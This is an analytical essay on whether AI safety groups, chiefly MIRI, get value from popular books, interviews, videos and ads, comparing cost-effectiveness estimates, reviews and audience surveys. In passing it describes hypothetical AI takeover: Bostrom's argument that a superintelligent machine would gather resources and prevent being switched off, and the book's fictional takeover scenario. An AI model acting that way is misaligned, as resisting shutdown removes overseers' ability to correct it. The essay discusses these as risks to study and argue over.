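# Are popular books and mass media a good use of AI safety organizations' resources?

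## Why MIRI moved from research to public communication

AI safety organizations try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing disasters, and most of them depend on donations. They can spend the money in three broad ways. Technical research, also called alignment research, aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Direct lobbying means meeting officials and legislators to win a specific decision, and here it includes briefings that may not legally count as lobbying. Outreach covers books, videos, interviews, advertisements, open letters and protests aimed at the public. Since 2023, some organizations have put much more of their effort into outreach, and people who share their fears disagree about whether that is wise.

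The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made the sharpest turn. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to hasten smarter-than-human AI, on the assumption that a more intelligent being would also be a more moral one. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on the danger instead. Its subject became superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, and extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all humans. (Surveys about extinction risk often add permanent loss of human control.)

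For most of its history, MIRI treated AI safety as a technical problem. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI then scaled back its alignment research, and in 2023 it began moving towards communications and governance. By 2025 it was promoting a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Yudkowsky goes to the mass media

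MIRI's shift to public communication began with a series of unplanned public appearances. In February 2023 Yudkowsky, who was on sabbatical and by his own account burned out, appeared on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. He told the hosts that he expected AI to kill everyone and that he had no winning strategy. When they asked about educating the world, he doubted how far it could scale. He thought that any hope would come from a technical solution, and that people who hoped for a political one had not understood the problem.

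On March 29, 2023, TIME published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a reply to an open letter that had called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. Yudkowsky demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted states to close the big computing clusters, track every specialized chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, lowering the cap as training methods grew more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He also explained why he now had a little hope. Friends had told him that people outside the industry, on first hearing of the danger, tended to conclude that perhaps nobody should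 build such systems. He found that saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years.

Around the same time, Yudkowsky made his case at length on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in an episode subtitled "Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization". Even sympathetic listeners complained that he assumed too much background knowledge.

Yudkowsky's TIME article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, according to Harlan Stewart of MIRI, and it prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site popular with people who work on AI risk, disagreed about whether the attention helped. One critic expected the proposal to fail and to make the field lose credibility with people who took the risk seriously but still wanted AI to improve the world. Another reader tested this worry by sending the article to four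 friends who had no connection with AI. One could not see why an AI would want to kill anyone, but deferred to the experts and favored slowing down drastically. Another also wanted safeguards, but found the piece overwrought and saw gaps in the argument. Neither side had much evidence, since page views measure curiosity and four friends of one forum member are a tiny sample.

Much of the quarrel was about the airstrike sentence. Defenders argued that any serious arms treaty ultimately rests on force and that Yudkowsky was only being frank about it. They pointed to Israel's strikes on a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and on a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to war. Opponents answered that in both cases a nuclear power had hit a country without nuclear weapons, so the strikes were no guide to what would happen if a data center in China were bombed. One opponent wrote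 that a higher risk of nuclear war would be justified if carrying on as usual meant a better than 99 percent chance of doom, but that at under 20 percent, the opponent's own estimate, the plan is "absolutely insane". Part of the apparent dispute about tone was therefore about the probability of doom. A member of MIRI's communications staff who had helped edit the draft later called the wording a mistake.

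MIRI still had access to prominent policymakers after the article. In December 2023, Senate leaders invited its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and fifteen others to a bipartisan forum on AI risk. Stewart recounts that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario. This is only modest evidence against the prediction that MIRI would lose credibility, because ChatGPT's success and public warnings from eminent AI scientists had made senators curious anyway.

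### The argument of 2024

MIRI turned this experience into a strategy in two documents. A strategy update in January 2024 ranked policy and communications above research, and on May 29 MIRI (2024) followed it with a communications strategy. The reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. Technical research will not make superintelligence safe in time.
2. Governments could agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI.
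3. They will not do so unless officials and voters understand the danger.
4. A blunt message will produce that understanding better than a softened one.

The claim that research is too slow rests on two estimates, one of how long safety work will take and one of how soon human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky noted that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 abilities, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when human-level general AI would arrive, and the median answer was nine years away. If both guesses are right, the safety work would be finished some two decades after human-level AI arrives. MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment work, its own and the whole field's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

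The failure of MIRI's own program is decent evidence about the lines of research MIRI chose, but weaker evidence about everyone else's. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, went through the Bankless interview claim by claim in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) and argued that alignment may be far easier than Yudkowsky claims. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy put the chance of extinction below 20 percent, against the 80 percent or more that he attributed to several people at the institute. He also complained that nobody can check MIRI's theory because it makes no novel predictions about anything before extinction. A defender replied that endpoints can be easier to foresee than the path, just as scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now. Another commenter weakened that reply by observing that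 a climate forecast for 2100 nearly always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to strike can say where it will be next month. These objections don't prove that research will succeed in time, but the public evidence falls well short of justifying the near-certainty behind MIRI's shift.

MIRI conceded in its January update that policy efforts to bring about a halt seemed very unlikely to save anyone, but said that every other plan looked worse. The argument therefore compares plans that are all unlikely to succeed, and a different estimate of the odds can easily reverse its conclusion. One forum reader illustrated this with rough figures. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is 99 percent likely if the field bets on research, and 95 percent likely if it bets on a ban, should work for the ban, while someone who puts the first figure at 10 percent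 should keep doing research.

A halt faces serious obstacles, and Yudkowsky had described the main one himself on Bankless. Governments might manage to ban a substance if scientists could calculate how much of it would end the world, but nobody can calculate the scale at which AI becomes lethal, and AI is profitable at every scale below that. Supporters of a halt answer that advanced chips are much harder to make than enriched uranium, which gives governments something to police. Skeptics respond that researchers can make plenty of progress with the computers they already have, so controlling chips would only buy time. MIRI also has a smaller fallback request, which is for governments and companies to set up an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects if they later decide to.

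People who expect research to succeed in time, or who think a halt is unattainable, should value MIRI's shift less. Outreach could still have some value to them, since public concern might also lead to laws weaker than a halt or to more research funding. But MIRI was not aiming for those outcomes. It feared that ordinary politics would reduce its demands to "ineffective compromises", and said that only a worldwide shutdown would be enough.

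### Whom to convince, and how bluntly

MIRI named policymakers and their staff as its main audience but judged that targeting them alone would be expensive and probably insufficient. Some policymakers cannot assess the arguments themselves and turn to advisers, and elected politicians want to please voters, so MIRI must reach both advisers and voters. American tax law was another reason, because it limits how much a charity of MIRI's type may spend on lobbying, although such charities commonly set up a sister organization with more freedom to lobby.

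Even if officials must understand the danger, mass media may not be the way to tell them. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, argued in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk. He thinks they lack information, and that experts who worry about persuasion and respectability have misread the problem. That supports MIRI's belief in plain speech. But his remedy is a "Direct Institutional Plan", which takes the case straight to institutions and is closer to lobbying than to publishing a bestseller. MIRI's January update also included a dissent from someone at the institute. The dissenter expected more, over the next one to three years, from influencing the AI companies' decision makers and building a scientific consensus than from regulation, and thought that MIRI's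 advantage was still in research.

MIRI gave three reasons for its blunt tone. Other groups already took the diplomatic approach, often while privately agreeing with MIRI, which left nobody making the case candidly. Audiences are tired of political language and notice when someone is handling them. And a demand as large as a worldwide shutdown makes no sense to a listener who has heard only a mild version of the danger. The last reason is the best because it ties the tone to the size of the request. An organization with a smaller request therefore has less reason to be as blunt. MIRI accepted that people might discount or disinvite it in the short term. It offered no measurements for any of this, and admitted that the effectiveness of interviews, podcasts and opinion pieces is hard to measure.

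### Could researchers do this work?

Readers who welcomed the January update still saw a practical difficulty, which was that MIRI had recruited people for their technical knowledge and interest in solving alignment, while outreach requires other talents. Their concern proved fairly accurate in the first year. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Mitchell Howe describes a communications team of two in January that hired three more people by the end of April. The writers made many false starts, and the new website missed its planned 2024 launch. Veterans knew how clever insiders misread MIRI's arguments, while the newcomers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, and each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. Some of the staff were disappointed by how little they had published. When MIRI posted its end-of-year update, a reader asked why it contained "barely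 any details" of what had been done, and an employee agreed, explaining that the year had gone into hiring and preparation. One slow year of building a team is weak evidence about what the team can do later, but a donor should still count it as a drawback of the change.

Supporters of the shift thought the greater failure came earlier. The anonymous essay *The Social Alignment Problem* argues that people worried about AI had written off the public as hopeless before seriously trying to reach it. Comments on an older forum post, *In defence of attempting unnatural or extreme strategies*, record the reasons insiders used to give against public outreach: nobody can control the public once it is involved, and mass outreach works too slowly to matter. The commenter who raised the worry about control reread his own list and found it unconvincing.

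Another supporter of the shift asked what would happen if 40 percent of people came to fear AI as much as the specialists do, say because machines had begun taking their jobs. The movement had spent a decade studying AI and had hardly any plan for using that agreement. This is a good point, but it is at least as strong a reason to draft laws and work out how to police AI chips as it is to persuade more people. MIRI did start a technical governance team for this kind of work.

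### How to compare a book with a laboratory

Put together, these disputes concern different links in one chain, and a simple formula keeps them apart:

impact per dollar = people reached per dollar × change per person × effect of that change on decisions − harms

Because the first three terms multiply, a very low value for any of them makes the product very low. A video with ten million viewers achieves nothing if no viewer changes their mind, or if no official cares that they did. Evaluators sometimes measure reach in viewer-minutes, where one viewer-minute is one person watching a video for one minute. A quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM) multiplies that minute by scores for who is watching, how well the message comes across and how much the evaluator wants the message spread.

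The harms, also measured per dollar, include lost credibility and the loss of talented people whom gloomy publicity steers away from research. One reader of MIRI's January update predicted that driving away talent would be its main result. The harms may also include violence. After a violent attack on an AI company's chief executive, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) suggested that the attack may have been a foreseeable consequence of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn fear into political action.

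The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. The marginal dollar is the next dollar spent, and its effect can differ from the average effect of the dollars already spent. Suppose a group spends $100,000 on a film, and 50,000 viewers come away newly worried about AI. If 40,000 of them would have become worried from the news that year anyway, the counterfactual effect is 10,000 people, at $10 each. Now a donor offers another $10,000 for advertising. Most of the people it reaches have already seen the film, so only 200 more become worried, at $50 each. The donor should use the $50 figure when comparing the advertising with a month of a researcher's salary.

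## What outreach money buys: readers, viewers and recruits

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, went on sale on September 16, 2025. It reached number 7 on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 on the hardcover list, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* (2025). The book was MIRI's main communications project of the year, and MIRI (2026) later told its supporters that it might never have made the list without their help. The rank therefore partly reflects MIRI's ability to mobilize people who already agreed with it.

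The evidence on sales is rough and includes no actual count, but it all fits tens of thousands of copies better than hundreds of thousands. Before publication, *What are we doing about the MIRI book inbound?* (2025) put pre-orders at about 5,000. The science writer Dana Mackenzie once estimated that a book needs 3,000 to 4,000 sales a week to make the Times list. The book missed Publishers Weekly's (2025) hardcover nonfiction top ten for launch week, which was based on bookstore and distributor data. But half of those ten titles were cookbooks, diet books or self-help, which the Times ranks separately. In early 2026, traders in the play-money Manifold market *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* gave a 78 percent chance to first-year sales of between 20,000 and 99,999 copies.

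The interviews reached far more people. Soares or Yudkowsky spoke with Hank Green, Ezra Klein and Sam Harris, among others. According to MIRI (2025), such appearances drew millions of views, and the costs of producing and promoting the book "have far exceeded any income", though it gives no figure for the book alone. The book's cost to MIRI in 2025 cannot have exceeded the organization's total spending that year, about $7.1 million.

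### MIRI's budget and its new advertisements

MIRI's move to outreach changed what it spent money on more than how much it spent. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and projected about $8 million for 2026: $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Most of the research money goes to governance, such as drafting a treaty and working out how to monitor AI chips, and only a little goes to technical alignment. A donor deciding between MIRI's outreach and its research is therefore mainly choosing between persuading people and preparing policy.

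Donors have backed this plan, though most of the money came from a few large ones. MIRI sought $6 million in a December 2025 fundraiser and raised $3.4 million, with $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In early 2026, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Together the gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

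MIRI has since diversified its outreach. By mid-2026 the book was available in seven other languages, and MIRI had started AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary channel that also covers jobs and privacy. MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will also read about extinction risk. It also promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary made by others, which sold around 80,000 cinema tickets in ten days. On the book's first anniversary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) offered 1,000 free e-books.

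In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic. It includes a short film for cinemas and plans for outdoor advertising in New York. The campaign's website, *Do not accept* (2026), imitates the terms and conditions that people click through without reading. One term is "You accept that this will very likely kill everyone." Visitors can open the sources for each term and sign a refusal.

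In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) doubted that the film would convince newcomers. rcc argued that the film does not define superintelligence, which viewers may confuse with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. It also makes people feel that extinction would be bad, which they already believed, without connecting extinction to AI. One reader replied that films like *The Terminator* have already made that connection, and that many people respond better when the emotion comes before the argument. Another thought any advertising was better than none.

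That last defense doesn't help a donor, who could pay for a different advertisement instead. MIRI could also check the critic's complaint cheaply by showing the film to a few hundred strangers and then asking them what the danger is. In its 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI said it still needed to hire someone to measure which messages work. Similarly, a commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* had asked for concrete reasons for a funder to choose MIRI over other organizations.

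### The price of a minute's attention

The most detailed public attempt to compare outreach projects concerns YouTube. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, wanted to do for AI safety what the evaluator GiveWell does for global health charities. They measured the quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) that a channel produces per dollar:

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

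The audience score, Qa, is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for viewers with more influence, money or relevant talent. The delivery score, Qf, is 1 for an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. The message score, Qm, runs from −1 to 1, so a video urging faster AI development could score −1. In their cost estimates, Abramovitch and Chen valued creators' unpaid time at a market salary and subtracted income from advertising and sponsors.

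The channels have very different budgets. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels in the comparison combined. Much of it came from the foundation Open Philanthropy. AI in Context, a channel run by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, spent $126,000 on a single video, including about $75,000 in staff time. That video still did well per dollar, which surprised Chen, who might have expected many cheap videos to do better.

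Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar. For comparison, a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement cost about $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen multiplied this by 3, because Americans are richer and more influential than the average person, and got about 24 QAVM per dollar. They did not include the cost of making the advertisement.

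The estimate for Miles depends heavily on his audience's score. Abramovitch and Chen estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a total cost of $1 million, or about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a score of 12 because it is unusually technical and because people in AI safety kept naming him. The other two scores were 1, so the result was about 380 QAVM per dollar. If they had given his audience a 4, as they did for Rational Animations, the result would have been about 126, below the range for good channels.

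The raw numbers were even less reliable than the scores. Miles replied that people had watched his own channel for 46 million minutes, and he estimated another 97 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. He calculated that the estimate understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the salary Miles had given up. Even at that cost, Miles's figures raise the result from 32 viewer-minutes per dollar to 144. However, donors cannot take credit for all of those minutes, because Computerphile already had an audience and some of Miles's early videos predate his funding.

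Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, also objected. The estimate had undercounted the time people spent watching his clips by a factor of ten and, he argued, included too many weeks of work in his costs. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch rejected the lower cost of $8,000 and insisted on $26,000, because creators could otherwise look efficient by not paying themselves. That rule is sound, and at the higher cost Trazzi's clips still get 160 unweighted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch rated the clips' overall quality at 0.1 and Trazzi rated it at 1, so the clips get 16 QAVM per dollar by Abramovitch's rating and 160 by Trazzi's.

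Minutes may also be the wrong unit, because the first minute that someone hears about extinction risk probably matters more than the hundredth. One commenter therefore ranked the channels by views per dollar, which put Trazzi's clips first at 217, compared with 7 for Miles. Abramovitch asked in reply when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long. Another reader answered that hardly anyone acts after a 30-minute video either, and that a short clip can at least steer a person's feed towards similar videos.

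Viewing time also doesn't measure whether viewers act. One commenter compared QAVM to the number of bed nets a charity has distributed, when donors want to know how many cases of malaria it prevented. Trazzi gave the example of a video that a small channel called Siliconversations made solely to get viewers to email their representatives. About 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails. A collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger Rational Animations drew more views but fewer emails. Abramovitch agreed that donors ultimately want to buy action, but defended viewing time as an imperfect proxy.

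The estimate also mostly covers channels that survived, so a donor who funds newcomers should expect worse results on average. Abramovitch acknowledged that it measures average rather than marginal effects, and he did not think it should cause large shifts in funding. It is still useful for ruling out projects, since one that buys a tenth as many minutes as its rivals needs some other justification.

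### What a book would have to add

Nobody has published the figures needed to do the same calculation for MIRI's book, so every input here is an assumption. Suppose 50,000 people get a copy, half of them read it, each reader spends 250 minutes on it, and the campaign costs $1 million. That gives 6.25 million reader-minutes, or about 6 per dollar.

One commenter on the video estimate calculated that *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's short film about superintelligence, had produced 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. Another, the founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles in newspapers and magazines, reported 254. None of the numbers in the table includes a quality score.

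| What the money buys | Minutes per dollar | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A popular book | 6 | Every input is an assumption |
| A Super Bowl advertisement | 8 | Leaves out production costs |
| Miles's videos, first estimate | 32 | Misses most of his viewers |
| Miles's videos, with his viewing figures | 144 | Includes Computerphile's existing audience |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 160 | Many viewers are idly scrolling |
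| *Writing Doom* | 228 | Guesses the cost from a $20,000 prize |
| Newspaper and magazine articles | 254 | Circulation may overstate readership |

To match a good video channel's 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, each minute of reading would need a combined quality score of 24 to 48. Even if the readers scored 6 as an audience, about what Trazzi suggested for technical podcasts, the book would have to convey its message four to eight times as well per minute as an average Miles video. Abramovitch planned to give books extra weight because reading takes more effort than watching, but even a fourfold advantage seems unlikely.

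If the book led to 3 million interview views of 7 minutes each, they would add 21 million minutes and raise the total to about 27 minutes per dollar. Most of that time would come from people who never opened the book, so on these figures the book is mainly a way of getting its authors invited onto programs. But Yudkowsky had already been on the Lex Fridman Podcast and in TIME without a new book to promote, so some of those invitations would have come anyway.

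Otherwise the case for a book depends on a few unusual readers: an official who changes a policy, a donor, or a student who changes careers. It is not absurd to hope that 10 of the 25,000 assumed readers, or one in 2,500, would become safety researchers who would otherwise have done something else. MIRI would then have paid $100,000 for each.

### Whom the popularizers recruited

The evidence on recruitment is thin, and the best of it again concerns Miles. Abramovitch asked around 50 people, most of them at a workspace and a social evening popular with San Francisco's AI safety crowd, which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. Everyone named Miles first, though Trazzi added that for years he was almost the only one. Three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. At a cost of $1 million, three recruits would come to about $333,000 each. The real cost per recruit is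 probably much lower, since Abramovitch can't have met all of them, though some might have found the field without Miles. It would be better to survey researchers about how they first heard of the problem, what made them change careers, and what they would otherwise be doing.

Among books, *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, has had the longest time to show results. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could pursue almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off. He concluded that people would have to work out how to control such a machine before building it. Although the book is dense, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates recommended it the following year. In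 January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, which used the money to fund research on AI safety.

Musk was already worried about AI when Bostrom's book appeared, so the book may not be why he made that gift. Weeks earlier, in June 2014, he had told the broadcaster CNBC that he invested in the AI company DeepMind partly to keep an eye on the technology. The book may only have sharpened his concern or given him a respectable source for it. If it did produce the gift, it paid for itself many times over.

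Later books are harder to credit with particular recruits. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, proposed that machines should remain uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behavior. His standing made other computer scientists more willing to take the subject seriously, but he had founded a research center on it three years before the book. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten. He also covered other threats, such as engineered pandemics, so readers he persuaded could reasonably have gone to work on one of those instead. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) describes actual research, on topics from biased algorithms to machines that learn by imitation, and is probably the most useful of the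 three to a student wondering what the job involves.

### Did Bostrom's book help start the race?

Critics of outreach argue that Bostrom's book recruited the wrong people. They say it persuaded ambitious technologists that superintelligence was possible and enormously important, and that some of them decided to build it themselves. Their main example is OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others launched in December 2015.

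Altman's own words give the charge some support. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and praised Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. Three months later he wrote to Musk, in an email made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, crediting him with getting many people interested, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, and it suits him to suggest that his critics share the responsibility, but he knows firsthand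 how OpenAI was founded.

The reply is that the AI race would have happened anyway. Facebook set up an AI laboratory in December 2013 and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, both before Bostrom's book came out. Altman's email named Google as the rival, and Musk has repeatedly said that he helped found OpenAI because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take the danger seriously enough. Advances in machine learning and the prospect of profit gave companies ample reason to compete even without Bostrom's book.

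This reply works better against the claim that the book caused the race than against the claim that it sped the race up. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google and others to hurry, so if warnings about superintelligence made OpenAI's founding even somewhat more likely, they may have left safety researchers with less time. The book probably contributed to OpenAI's founding but probably wasn't decisive, since Musk and Altman both plainly stated another motive. The same doubt applies to the benefits that supporters of outreach claim. If Musk would have helped start OpenAI without Bostrom's influence, he might also have given the $10 million without it.

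The episode exposes a weakness in QAVM, which has no term for readers who accept a book's premise and draw the opposite conclusion to the author's. If a billionaire read about the danger and founded an AI company, the book would earn a very high audience score, and a high message score too, because Bostrom's message was about safety. The influential readers who make a book worth its price are also the ones who can do the most damage this way. Yudkowsky and Soares left less room for this than Bostrom did. Bostrom discussed at length the advantage that the first project to reach superintelligence might gain, whereas the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rules out a safe winner.

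## Do books, talks and warnings change people's minds?

Reaching readers and viewers does little good unless some of them change their minds. Many people who already follow the AI debate, a demanding audience, read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as soon as it came out. Several who share the authors' fear of superintelligence disliked the argument.

### How informed readers received the book

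Clara Collier's main objection in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, was that Yudkowsky and Soares do not defend an assumption their argument needs. They claim that humanity will get only one try at controlling a superintelligence. That follows if AI leaps from below human ability to far above it, because lessons from weaker systems would then be useless. If progress is more gradual, researchers can learn from each generation of AI before building the next. Collier found two sentences about such a leap in the book's introduction and no defense of it anywhere. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his argument does not depend on a sudden leap.

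Collier also disagreed with people who recommend the book because they think any alarm about AI is useful. Its authors want to ban anyone from owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She argued that such a drastic rule makes sense only to someone who accepts their particular story about how AI will develop.

Jakub Kraus argued in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025) that the book fails to settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before superintelligence arrives. In the book's fictional takeover, a company trains an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, and does no real safety testing in a world with no meaningful AI regulation. Kraus thought the public would become alarmed before things got that far. By September 2026, polls did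 find that most Americans were worried about AI.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, thinks an AI takeover is much less likely than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests, at between 1 and 40 percent. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he favored pursuing many partial measures at once, both technical and political. He worried that readers would give up if they believed that only a worldwide ban could save them and that no ban would ever happen. He had already met someone like this, who took AI takeover seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but who equated "AI safety" with stopping AI, thought that was a dumb idea, and was annoyed to keep hearing it. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big reason for this reaction.

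That is one man's guess about one conversation, but losing a donor of that size would cost the field far more than any book campaign would. Even so, MacAskill was agnostic about whether the authors' message does more good than harm. Another commenter noted that people like MacAskill accept many of MIRI's practical concerns, but the authors chose to emphasize the claim they reject, that doom is nearly certain.

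Other reviews were friendlier. A *Book Review* on LessWrong suggested only adding "probably" before "dies", while Transformer's *Book Review* called the book a chore to read but said it should be a wake-up call. None of these reviewers was new to the subject, and Collier said she could not guess whether newcomers would find the book convincing. The reviews are therefore good evidence of the argument's quality, but they don't show much about how well it persuades people.

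In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares answers the expected advice to be milder by repeating MIRI's point that audiences notice when someone is trying to manage their reactions. He adds that rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted terrorism would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and that there may not be time to move the public gradually from one worry to the next. He recalls a dinner at which guests raised the danger of terrorists using AI, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of AI that improves itself and wipes everyone out. The point about rules is sound for anyone who wants a halt, but the dinner shows only that frankness can work on an official in private.

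### An evening at Harvard

The best direct test of the book's message took place on March 11, 2026, when Soares spoke about the book at Harvard. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience just before and after the event. Soares talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

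About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. In all, 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

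Newcomers moved the most:

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing before. The ten experts were self-described, and only two of them changed their answer, so their apparent drop may be chance. Agreement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent. People also became somewhat more confident in their estimates, especially those who had heard only a little before.

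Since the two surveys were about an hour apart, little besides the event could have changed the answers. But some people may have raised their number because they could tell what the speaker hoped for, even though the survey was anonymous. A control group that heard a different talk would have helped measure this. Nobody surveyed the audience again a week or a month later, so the change may have faded within days. Soares gave the talk and co-authored the study, so he had an interest in the result.

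The audience was also unusual. Its mean estimate before the talk was 50.5 percent, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. A talk like this seems to work best on newcomers, but more than four-fifths of the 89 already knew at least a moderate amount about the subject.

Noah Wilson tried a shorter treatment on about 100 people, who spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. This is weaker evidence than the Harvard surveys, since people who have just read a warning may overstate how much it changed them.

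### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography, and that this suits the AI companies. If they are right, outreach about extinction could do damage by succeeding. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

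One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. Some also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

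The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about 6 or 7 percent of the scale's range, which is small but not bad for five headlines. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

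If the extinction warnings distracted people from present harms, concern about those harms should have fallen. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. In the second, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was the largest. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

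These results are fairly good evidence against the charge when it concerns ordinary people's worries, because a person can worry about two things at once. But legislatures have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space, so discussion of extinction could still crowd out other subjects there, and a survey of individuals would not detect it.

### Concern is not the same as action

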